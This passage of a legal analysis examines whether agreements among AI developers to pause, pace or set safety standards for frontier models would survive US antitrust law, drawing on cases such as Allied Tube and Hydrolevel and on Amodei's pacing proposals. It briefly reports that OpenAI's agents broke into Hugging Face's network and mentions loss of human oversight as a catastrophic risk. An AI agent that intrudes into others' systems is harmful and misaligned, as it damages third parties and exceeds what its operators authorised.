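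1. A professional body issues the rule.
2. The rule does not directly affect price or the level of output.
3. The rule seeks to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge what professionals sell them.

He thinks his rule could plausibly meet all three. The Supreme Court has called engineering a learned profession. The rule would prohibit a defective product without setting prices or quantities. And AI engineers know much better than their clients whether a system is safe, just as a dentist knows more than a patient about a filling.

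O'Keefe claims only that there is a "colorable" argument against applying the per se rule, meaning one plausible enough for a court to take seriously. He does not claim that the developers' rule would be lawful or that it would survive rule-of-reason review.

O'Keefe's closest analogy is to medical codes that forbid unscientific treatment. He reasons that such codes are so common that a court would hesitate to condemn them all per se. He also draws an analogy to engineering codes. NSPE's code tells engineers to put public safety first, to approve only documents that meet the applicable standards, and to withdraw from a project if the client insists on less. NSPE's ethics board has said in published opinions that an engineer could neither drop emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money nor write software that would understate the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe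 knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering code apart from *Professional Engineers*, and concludes that similar rules for AI engineers would be fairly safe.

That conclusion is too reassuring. A client whose engineer insists on exit lights has little reason to sue, because the client still gets a building at slightly higher cost. But a rule that kept an advanced model off the market would deprive buyers of something many would pay a lot for, and the *Buist* subscribers have already sued over an alleged slowdown.

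### Are AI engineers a profession?

When the Supreme Court called engineering a learned profession, it was describing people who design bridges and buildings. States license many of those engineers and can take away their right to practise. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and many of the people who do it studied mathematics or physics. The organisation that writes the US licensing exams for engineers introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people sat it.

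A court might accept a serious professional association even if its members are not licensed, since the reasoning in *California Dental* depended more on patients' difficulty in judging dental services than on the dentists' status. But AI engineers rarely have clients of their own. A chatbot subscriber deals with a company, not with the engineers who trained the model.

O'Keefe's rule would also bind individuals, while a safety agreement binds companies. Footnote 17 distinguishes a profession from a business, and developers are businesses. If their chief executives signed a pact and called it a code of ethics, a court would still judge it as a pact. A genuine code would only oblige engineers to refuse certain work. Their employer could give that work to someone else, so the code would slow a developer down only if most people with the necessary skills had joined. A code with that much support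 would begin to resemble the trial lawyers' boycott, though without the demand for more money.

Many engineers at the leading developers hold shares or options, which weakens O'Keefe's point in the rule's favour that engineers arguably have nothing to gain from it. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in summer 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more.

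Those holdings create different incentives. A halt may benefit engineers at the leading company, because rivals cannot overtake it, and hurt engineers at a company that is catching up. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, has already called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Shares would not automatically defeat an engineers' code, since the California dentists also had a financial interest. But they would make the code much harder to present as disinterested in the way the *Koefoot* court had in mind.

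### Is refusing to build a limit on output?

O'Keefe argues in footnote 29 that "level of output" means a level above zero, so an agreement never to build a product would not count as restricting output, even though it may look like the most complete restriction possible. Producers who agree to sell fewer units can charge more for each one, but they can't profit from scarcity if they sell none.

The point works best for a product that stands alone, but an AI developer that withholds its next model still sells its current one. Suppose two developers each charge $20 a month and plan to offer a better model at the same price. If they agree to hold the new models back, subscribers keep paying $20 for the old ones, and neither developer has to improve its service or cut its price to keep its subscribers. The developers may still profit even though their output of new models is zero.

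The cases divide on this point. The trial lawyers who joined the boycott accepted no new appointments while it lasted, and the U.S. Supreme Court called that a restraint on output. The lawyers wanted higher pay, however, which O'Keefe's engineers would not. The Indiana dentists refused to send X-rays with claims, and the Court reviewed their agreement under the rule of reason. O'Keefe himself lists refusals to produce certain products among the agreements that courts usually condemn per se. Felstead likewise thinks that a contract to pause development risks being treated as an output restriction on its face. Footnote 29 would give a defendant a respectable argument, but developers should not rely on it for a pause during which they all keep selling their existing models.

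### How much can buyers judge for themselves?

Ordinary subscribers resemble the patients in *California Dental*. A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot cannot easily tell whether the model or the wording of the question was at fault. Subscribers also cannot find out how a model behaves in situations they have never tried.

Corporate buyers are better able to protect themselves. A bank can run its own tests, hire specialists and demand warranties. In *Indiana Federation*, the Court thought that insurers could look after patients' interests because they employed dentists to review claims and competed for customers. Elhauge and Geradin, whom O'Keefe quotes, partly doubt this because an insurer may also profit from misusing an X-ray to refuse a proper claim. Even a well-equipped bank usually cannot see a developer's training data or internal test results, so some information gap remains.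 Developers who rely on that gap to justify their agreement should collect evidence of its size, such as dangerous faults that they found and their customers' tests had missed.

Plaintiffs could make the opposite argument by citing Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Clubic, he said developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. If he is right, buyers already reward safety, and competition in AI works much as the Supreme Court assumed it did in engineering.

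Even a large information gap may not justify keeping a model from buyers. If buyers lack information, the obvious remedy is to publish test results in a common format or certify the models that pass. A plaintiff would propose that as the less restrictive alternative, and the AMA lost partly because it had no answer to a similar proposal. Developers might reply that detailed results would teach attackers how to misuse a model, or that few buyers could interpret them, but they would need to prove it. *California Dental* is a limited precedent because the advertising rules in that case left every dental service on sale.

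### Why harm to third parties does not count

O'Keefe says that the market failure cannot be the risk that unsafe AI creates for the public. He reads *California Dental* as requiring that the rule benefit the product's consumers. A court applying the rule of reason examines competition in a market, and someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to cause may never have bought any AI service. Economists call such harm an externality, and governments commonly deal with externalities through regulation, as they do with pollution.

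Developers cannot justify an agreement to prevent this kind of harm by arguing that buyers are uninformed either, because a person who wants a model's help with a weapon knows what he is buying.

Nor can competitors justify an agreement by saying that it stops a wrong. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court condemned an agreement among dress manufacturers to boycott shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court relied on that case in *Indiana Federation* when it said that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because the practice may be unlawful. A court would reject the same defense from developers who agreed to withhold models that they believed a statute already prohibited.

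This rules out danger to everyone, the main reason for most proposals to pause. But some harm to outsiders also hurts the buyer. If a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's network, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the victim may sue the company that deployed it. A model less likely to break into other networks is a better product for the buyer, and developers can claim that part of the benefit as an ordinary improvement in quality.

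### Catastrophe as a loss of output

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has tried to put catastrophic risk in antitrust terms. In a LinkedIn post described by Clubic, he argued that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary-restraints doctrine protects them.

An invented example shows when a pause would raise expected output. Suppose that an AI disaster would lead governments to close the market for ten years, or 120 months, and that developers propose a six-month pause. The pause removes six months of output, which is 5% of 120 months, so it raises expected output only if it cuts the probability of the disaster by more than five percentage points. If it cuts the probability by one point, buyers lose six months of output to save an expected 1.2 months.

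No developer can currently prove figures like these. The whole market has never closed, and the Indiana dentists lost partly because they could not point to a single harmed patient. It would be easier to support the smaller claim that common safeguards would prevent safety failures from interrupting a developer's output, as one did when OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack. If the developers could show this, they would have a benefit that buyers actually receive.

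The engineers similarly argued that low bids cost clients more in the end, and the court still struck down their rule. Lawrence's argument therefore needs a mechanism other than the general tendency of competition to make firms careless. One possibility is that an accident at one developer could lead governments to shut down all the others, which would give each developer a reason to want a common test. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests could support a colourable argument for applying the rule of reason, by analogy with products such as college football that depend on coordination between competitors. The analogy is strained, because developers have sold AI models for years without any agreement to pause.

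The ancillary-restraints doctrine requires a joint activity that the restraint helps the parties carry out, but Lawrence's argument offers only a purpose, preventing a catastrophe. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made a similar point in Clubic. He said the developers had limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. His suggestion helps only if the joint work is real and could not proceed without the delay.

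A defender could also argue that frontier AI poses a different kind of risk from a badly designed bridge. Felstead separates catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human oversight, from AI's effects on jobs or privacy. After a bridge fails, clients learn to choose their next engineer more carefully, whereas an extreme AI accident might leave no market in which to learn. This is probably the best moral argument for treating AI differently. Legally, it conflicts with the Court's statement in *Professional Engineers* that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad, even if its benefits have occasional exceptions. Felstead himself proposes that Congress amend a research statute to cover safety pauses, because the statute currently excludes output restrictions.

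An antitrust expert took the opposing view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. The expert favoured agency guidance over an exemption and objected to any test that weighs harm to competition against benefits of another kind. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such balancing, the expert wrote, and the agencies lack the expertise for it. The expert also objected that if safety counted, defendants could invoke any other fashionable social or economic goal.

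That objection is persuasive against a defence based on danger to the public, but not against one based on safety as a quality that buyers want. A model that follows its owner's instructions more reliably is a better product, just as a faster model is. The disagreement is about whose safety a court may consider, and under present law developers can safely rely only on the buyer's.

### Reasons to record and reasons to avoid

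Before they sign anything, developers should write down why they need the agreement and keep the evidence for each reason. These reasons have some prospect of a hearing:

- **Buyers cannot compare models for safety.** A common test would let them, and the Supreme Court recognised in *Allied Tube* (1988) that safety standards can benefit competition. The file should contain faults that customers missed and examples of incompatible or misleading safety claims.
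- **Unsafe models cost the people who buy them.** Incident records, repair bills and legal claims against customers are all useful evidence.
- **The parties could not do the joint work without the restriction.** The promises that let developers test each other's unreleased models are one example. Emails from the negotiations can prove that neither side would have given access without them.
- **Safety failures interrupt supply.** The evidence would include suspended services, postponed releases and customers who delayed a purchase. No court has yet accepted this reason for an AI agreement, so it should not stand alone.

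Other reasons would do more harm than good, however sincerely the developers believe them:

- **"Racing makes us careless."** This is the engineers' defence.
- **"Customers want something that is bad for them."** The Indiana dentists lost with this argument.
- **"We need higher margins to pay for safety research."** Felstead warns that an agreement not to undercut each other would be open to per se treatment as price fixing, even if the money went to safety.
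- **"A pause will force Congress to act."** The trial lawyers' boycott did produce legislation, and the Supreme Court held that this aim did not protect it.

The *Buist* plaintiffs already rely on the July statement in which senior employees acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down, so a new preamble about informed buyers will look like an afterthought unless earlier documents support it. If the pressure to race is the developers' main reason, they can still take it to Congress, as the Supreme Court in *Alston* told the NCAA to do with its request for special treatment.

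## Define what the agreement restricts

The choice of what to restrict affects the agreement's classification more than any other choice. A justification supports only the restrictions that it explains. If buyers cannot judge a model's safety, developers have a reason to adopt a common test, but not to agree to release nothing before July. Drafters should therefore list everything that the agreement would forbid or delay, and ask whether each item would make the parties produce less.

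### Why courts condemn limits on output

A company that cuts its own output usually loses customers to its rivals. If all the large sellers cut output together, buyers have nowhere else to go, so prices rise or quality falls. Courts therefore treat an agreement to produce less much like an agreement to charge more. In *Board of Regents*, the college football case, the Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily condemn both per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead).

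The Court nevertheless declined to apply the per se rule in that case. The NCAA's plan limited each college to six television appearances in two seasons and barred colleges from selling their games outside the plan. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia, which could have sold more games, sued. The Court accepted that the plan limited output, but it applied the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other unless they first agree on rules such as the size of the field and the number of players.

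Felstead also mentions judges' lack of experience with an arrangement as a possible reason for leniency. The opinion offers little support for this. The Court said that its decision did not rest on inexperience, and added in a footnote that limits on price and output generally justify the per se rule "without inquiry into the special characteristics of a particular industry". Developers who argue that AI is too new for the per se rule will have to answer that footnote.

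The Court applied the rule of reason, but it still asked whether football needed this particular limit. The NCAA claimed that the plan kept teams evenly matched. The trial judge had found that it did not, and colleges remained free to spend as much as they liked on their teams. Developers would face the same question. They may need shared rules to run a common safety test, but that does not mean they need a limit on releases.

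### When slower innovation counts as less output

A pacing agreement may set no numerical limit like the NCAA's six appearances, and developers might sell more services every month while it is in force. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed". That definition concerns regulation, but a contract with the same content would be an agreement between competitors about when to make a product.

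Suppose four developers each release a new flagship model every six months, then agree to release only one a year each. Over two years, buyers get eight new models instead of sixteen. A plaintiff could call this a cut in output or quality, since subscribers would pay the same price for older models. The developers would have a weak defense if they pointed to growing sales, because a court compares what happened with what would have happened without the agreement.

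Competitors can also restrict output by limiting their hours. In the 1970s, car dealers around Detroit agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and most weekday evenings. This gave customers less time to shop around, even though the dealers set no prices or sales quotas. The Federal Trade Commission found the agreement unlawful without relying on the per se rule, and the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld that finding in 1992.

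Amodei distinguishes pacing AI development from pausing it. In November 2026 he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The distinction matters a great deal for policy but little for how antitrust law classifies an agreement. Competitors who agree to cut output by a tenth are still restricting output, although buyers lose less than they would in a complete halt.

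### From shared tests to a release calendar

The kinds of promise that developers are considering run from very low risk to very high risk.

Developers might agree only on how to measure whether a model can break into a computer network. Each would still decide whether to run the test and what to do about the result. Because this agreement wouldn't change anyone's output and would give buyers a common measure, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition.

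**Disclosure duties.** A promise to publish test results takes away a developer's freedom to keep bad results private. It gives customers more information, unlike the Indiana dentists' agreement to withhold it. But a duty to publish 30 days before release also imposes a 30-day wait, which the parties can avoid by requiring publication on the day of release instead.

**A minimum safety standard** is the first of these restrictions to keep products off the market, so buyers who would have accepted a cheaper, riskier model can no longer get one. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, because standards can help buyers and any firm may sell once its product complies. But if no developer can meet the standard for a year, the parties have in effect agreed to a one-year ban.

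A promise to **halt at a capability threshold** can stop development as well as sale, and the capability that triggers the halt may be one that customers want to pay for. For example, a model that is good at attacking software may also be the best at finding faults in a customer's own code. The parties' best defence is that a developer can resume work as soon as it adds the required safeguards. That defence is much weaker if one developer's halt also stops its rivals.

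A **compute limit** prevents a developer that has reached it from training a larger model, however safe the developer can prove that model to be. The parties could argue that computing power is only an input and that better algorithms would let them improve their models without using more of it. But an agreement to limit an input can also be illegal. After a poor harvest of durum wheat, macaroni makers agreed to use a blend that was half durum and half other wheat. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the FTC's finding that they had illegally held down the price of durum. Developers who agreed to use fewer chips could face the same claim from chip makers, as well as a claim from their own customers.

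Under a **timed pause**, the parties stop training or releasing models until an agreed date, and none of them can resume earlier by making its model safer. This restricts output on its face, so plaintiffs would invoke the per se rule, and a court could well agree.

An agreement on a shared release calendar is riskier still, even if it delays nobody for long. A developer that knows its rivals' release dates can stop hurrying, and models that have already passed every test must wait their turn with no safety reason for the delay.

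OpenAI's charter makes a broader promise than any of these. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it. Any agreement that carried out the promise as written would end all competition between the two companies, so their lawyers would have to defend it as something close to a merger.

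### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
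4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with help from an auditor.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

A failed test would affect more than the next release. Alaga and Schuett want developers to restrict access to similar models they have already released, so customers could lose a service they use every day. Developers would also stop publishing related research. Because nobody can withdraw a model after its files become public, participants should not publish the files of frontier models at all. This last restriction would apply even when no model had failed a test. In antitrust terms, it is a separate agreement not to offer a type of product, and it needs its own justification.

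The scheme does not define which models count as "similar". Similarity might depend on architecture, size, training data or computing power. A broader definition would remove more products from sale after a single failure.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The table sets their view of each one's practical merits beside Felstead's view of its antitrust risk.

| Version | How it works | Alaga and Schuett on its merits | Felstead on its antitrust risk |
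|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing but face public pressure | Most feasible, least desirable | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign one contract, monitor each other and may pay penalties | Better than voluntary pausing, but not ideal | Considerable, with a danger of per se treatment |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor | Close to the best balance of benefit and feasibility | Lower than for a direct pact, but may still work as a joint limit on output |
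| Pausing requirements | A law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator enforces them | Preferable to a pausing agreement | No violation when developers comply with the law |

Alaga and Schuett say they are not antitrust experts and recommend getting an opinion from a specialist firm. But they suggest that developers could avoid the antitrust problem by each making an agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members would have to pause whenever another member's model failed.

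A membership rule is still an agreement among the members, as the cases against the engineers' society and the NCAA show. Separate contracts with one auditor can also create an agreement among competitors if they make each developer's conduct depend on the others'.

The third step creates most of the legal risk, because it stops developers whose own models have not failed a test. The parties could replace it with a duty to test. When notified of a failure, each developer would run the same test on its similar models, stop work on those that failed and continue with the rest. If two models share a dangerous capability, both should fail, so the parties would keep much of the safety benefit. They would lose some protection against dangers that the test misses.

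The terms for resuming work also need attention, because under the pausing agreement the developers decide collectively when work may restart. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a vote may raise antitrust concerns. Voting would let companies decide when a competitor could return to the market, and those that had fallen behind would benefit from opposing a restart. Alaga and Schuett note a similar incentive in a variation with several auditors, where a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

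### The limits in Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Holland & Knight identifies four things that developers might limit under his proposal, each with a different antitrust risk.

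**Capability checkpoints.** A developer whose model showed a stated ability would have to obtain certain safety certifications before continuing. Holland & Knight's example is a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a set success rate. This restriction is the easiest of the four to defend, provided that developers can obtain the certifications. If nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that such a model is safe, the checkpoint becomes a pause with no end date. A checkpoint before release would restrict developers less than one that stops development.

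**Training compute.** An agreed maximum is a quantity limit and has the problems described above. Developers could instead use compute to decide which models need testing, with less legal risk. An agreement to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute doesn't limit anyone's output, as a maximum would. Amodei seems to have moved away from caps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he preferred capability thresholds, to be set by a qualified agency, in his November proposals for legislation.

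The phrase **"the structure of training runs"** could cover very different restrictions. A rule that developers must isolate AI agents from the internet during training resembles a workplace safety rule and is clearly connected to the Hugging Face attack. A ban on a promising training method is much riskier, because developers compete largely by finding better methods. To agree on such a ban, they might also have to reveal which methods they use.

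**Using AI to build AI.** Amodei's November proposals included a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait. Neither Anthropic's wait nor compliance with a law would involve an agreement between competitors. If competitors agreed on the same period by contract, however, they would be limiting how fast each could innovate, whatever their tests showed. They could point out that customers would still get the new model at once. The delay would affect the next generation, so the immediate harm would be smaller than in a pause on releases, but a plaintiff could still argue that the parties had agreed not to use their best research tool.

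Elon Musk suggested nearly the opposite. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to withhold capabilities would preserve competition in research, but customers would feel the loss immediately, and the developers could keep using the withheld models themselves.

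Amodei's reasons for slowing down will also influence how a court reads the agreement's limits. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. A plaintiff would quote this as evidence that the parties wanted the delay itself. A checkpoint that a good model could pass in a week would do little to achieve that delay, so developers who want the extra year will be tempted to set checkpoints that no model can pass.

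### Safety floors and ceilings on improvement

A floor sets the minimum safety a product must have and lets every firm exceed it. A ceiling limits how good a product may be or how soon a firm may improve it. Three disputes from other industries show why antitrust law treats floors and ceilings differently.

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been sharing patents on pollution-control devices since the 1950s, supposedly to clean up car exhaust faster. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to make sure none of them got ahead, and that they had agreed to install devices only on dates all of them accepted. In 1964, they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers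 found they could equip their 1966 models.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied. The settlement prohibited them from agreeing to delay the installation of pollution controls. Farmers also sued over smog damage to their crops, but the Ninth Circuit held in 1973 that they could not recover treble damages because their losses were outside the market in which the companies had allegedly restrained competition.

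*SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015) concerned a table saw that stops within milliseconds when its blade touches skin. The inventor's company, SawStop, offered to license the technology to the established manufacturers, but none adopted it. SawStop alleged that several had agreed during a trade association's 2001 annual meeting to refuse the technology, because if one manufacturer made safer saws, injured customers could sue the others for failing to do so. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, revived the boycott claim by two to one.

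The same court rejected SawStop's complaint that the manufacturers had kept its technology out of an industry safety standard. The standard did not prohibit SawStop's saws, so the company could still sell them. The boycott claim never reached trial either, because the courts later ruled that SawStop had sued too late. AI developers may likewise decline to make an expensive safeguard compulsory in a standard, but they must not agree with each other not to use it.

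In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market made a joint public commitment to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and on some heavier vehicles three years later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, announced the commitment with an insurance-funded research institute. The agency estimated that automatic emergency braking would become standard three years sooner under the commitment than through regulation.

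The design of the carmakers' commitment protected them under antitrust law. They had no exemption, and encouragement from a federal agency is not one. They promised buyers more equipment by a deadline, and any company could act earlier. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo met the target about three years early. The companies kept setting their own prices, and none had to stop selling anything while waiting for the others.

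A critic could still object that a common deadline reduces the pressure on slow companies. A carmaker that might have fitted the brakes in 2019 to match Volvo knew that its other competitors had until 2022. The agreed standard was also modest, and in 2024 the agency issued a much stricter rule that includes braking for pedestrians. An agreement on a minimum standard can also still draw an investigation. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to reduce emissions faster than proposed weaker federal rules would have required. It closed the investigation a few months later without bringing a case.

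AI makes the distinction harder to apply because developers would often be holding back the product itself, not just a safety device. According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg said that refusing to build better cars is very different from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. The comparison supports a rule against releasing a model that has failed a safety test. But customers who want a faster car also see speed as an improvement. A minimum safety standard therefore limits capability whenever developers cannot meet it, and a court will want to know whether they can.

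### Can wording change the result?

John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge wants developers to present slower releases as a side effect of joint safety protocols. According to Clubic, he explained that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at the parties' intentions.

Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warns that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to accusations of collusion over quality, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to do more than emissions rules required. Developers could make a similar mistake while trying to be helpful. Safer models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which annoys customers, so the parties to a safety agreement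 might promise not to add stricter filters than their rivals, which would keep their products less safe.

Bergmayer and Alford worry about different promises, and an agreement could contain both. Developers who followed Bergmayer's advice would still face the problem Alford describes if their joint protocol capped what each could do.

The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts two descriptions of a plan. In one, companies say that they "will collectively slow capability development". In the other, they say that they will invest jointly in safety research while "independently determining our development timelines". The firm rightly expects a court to view these very differently. But the second description is not only better worded. It also makes a different promise, because it leaves each company free to release a model at any time.

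Rewording the agreement without changing what the parties promise would achieve little. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court looked at how the teams actually operated and gave little weight to the legal form of their joint licensing company. Likewise, if a "joint safety protocol" had an appendix listing the earliest date on which each party could release its next model, a judge would treat it as an agreement on release dates.

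Drafters can check their text by asking whether a developer may release a model as soon as it passes every agreed test, without asking anyone. If so, the agreement probably sets only a safety floor. If the developer must still wait for a date, a vote or a competitor, the agreement restricts more than unsafe models, and calling the delay a side effect will not help the parties.

The parties' description of the agreement can still be used as evidence against them. An agreement that contains only tests will be harder to defend if the chief executives announce it as a slowdown, because plaintiffs will say the tests are a cover for a promise to slow down. The announcement should describe what the parties have actually agreed to do.

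### Drafting the restriction

Two versions of a promise about cyber capabilities show the difference that drafting can make:

- "No party will release a model with advanced cyber capabilities before 1 July."
- "A party will not release a model that fails the published cyber test until the model passes. It may release the model on the day it passes, and it may adopt stricter safeguards at any time."

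The second version has an objective trigger. The parties should fix the test's tasks, conditions and failing score before they know whose model will fail. A vague trigger such as "advanced cyber capabilities" would let competitors argue over its meaning and decide after the event who must stop. Alaga and Schuett expect the decision to resume work to require some discretion, because test results alone may not show whether a developer understands the danger well enough. The agreement should therefore list the factors the decision-maker may consider, and exclude commercial effects and other developers' progress.

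An agreement that lets developers release a model the day it passes the test does not need exceptions that delay release for an orderly launch or for slower members. If the test takes three weeks, the parties can justify a three-week delay, but any longer delay needs its own safety reason.

Developers should be free to advertise safeguards stricter than the agreement requires, as well as to adopt them. Competition on safety is one of the benefits that the parties can claim for their agreement, and a clause against "disparaging" other members' safety records would undermine that competition.

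Neither version needs to limit training compute, the number of releases or the size of models, and only the first sets a release date. Without limits on quantities or dates, the second version doesn't guarantee the general slowdown that some people want, because a developer with a strong safety team might pass every test and hardly slow down. It also can't make everyone wait a year regardless of test results.

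An expiry date ends a restriction instead of postponing a product. AI changes so quickly that a test from early 2026 may provide little evidence about a model released in 2027. The parties might let the agreement lapse after 12 months unless new evidence shows that the danger remains and that the test still detects it. Renewal should require a new decision, because automatic renewal gives nobody a reason to look at the evidence.

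Finally, the parties should record which less restrictive options they considered and why they rejected each one, with test results where they have them. A plaintiff may propose one of these options in court, and an explanation written before the dispute is more convincing than one that lawyers compose later. For a model with dangerous cyber skills, the options might include publishing a warning, releasing the model in stages or giving access only to verified customers. If verified access would deal with most of the danger, the parties should adopt it instead.

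## Put decisions in disinterested hands

If developers promise to withhold any model that fails a published test, someone has to write the test and someone has to decide whether a model passed. The developers know the most about both tasks, but each would gain from a test that its own models pass and its rivals' models fail. Courts have dealt with this problem in older industries, where manufacturers helped write the safety standards for their own products.

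### Steel conduit against plastic

Electricians run wires through buildings inside pipes called conduit. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit but not plastic. A maker of plastic conduit asked the NFPA to approve its product, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

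Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and their sales agents to pack the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155 people, including the wife of a sales director, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The resulting lawsuit reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), where Allied's own lawyer said that the steel side had 230 votes.

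The plastics company appealed to the NFPA's board, which turned it down because the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them. The plastics company then sued. A jury applying the rule of reason found Allied liable and awarded $3.8 million before trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside, treating the campaign as a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The federal appeals court in New York restored the verdict in an opinion by Judge Lumbard, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two.

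The steel companies had scientific evidence that burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and they were free to present it to the NFPA as forcefully as they liked. They became liable because they won by packing the meeting with people who shared their financial interest.

The opinion also contains the passage most useful to AI developers. The Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, which is why such agreements attract suspicion. But safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and if the procedure stops members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the result. The Court said that this potential had led most lower courts to apply the rule of reason. O'Keefe rightly calls the passage dicta, meaning that the Court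 did not need it to decide the case, but lower courts still take the Court's dicta seriously.

### The letter that ruined Hydrolevel

Two well-placed officials can do as much harm as 230 voters. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. Hydrolevel's device cut off the fuel after a brief delay, so that bubbles and surges in the water did not trigger it needlessly.

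According to Justice Blackmun's 1982 opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, M&M responded through John James, a vice president who was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. Because he labelled it "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the subcommittee.

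Hardin's reply warned that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This was misleading because a manufacturer could allow for the delay by mounting the device higher. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and M&M's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

ASME sent Hydrolevel a clarification in 1972, but customers stayed wary. Two years later ASME investigated and cleared all its officials, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. He disclosed this to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

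M&M settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, settled for $75,000. ASME fought the case, and the trial court entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against it. The appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered a new calculation. Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, puts the eventual judgment at $4.5 million, more than five times the two settlements combined.

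ASME had gained nothing from the scheme, but the Supreme Court held it liable because Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably took his letter as ASME's opinion. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise its officials, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for misconduct. Justice Powell objected in dissent that a volunteer organisation cannot protect itself from this kind of abuse, but ASME had already started to do so by publishing all written questions about its codes together with its answers. In a few cases, the extra review had exposed technical errors.

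A body that tests AI models would face the same risk. If one of its officials told a bank that a small developer's model "would never pass", and the official was secretly helping a larger rival, the body could owe treble damages. The Court distinguished good-faith interpretations with reasonable support in health or safety, which nobody had challenged in that case.

### How the American Petroleum Institute won

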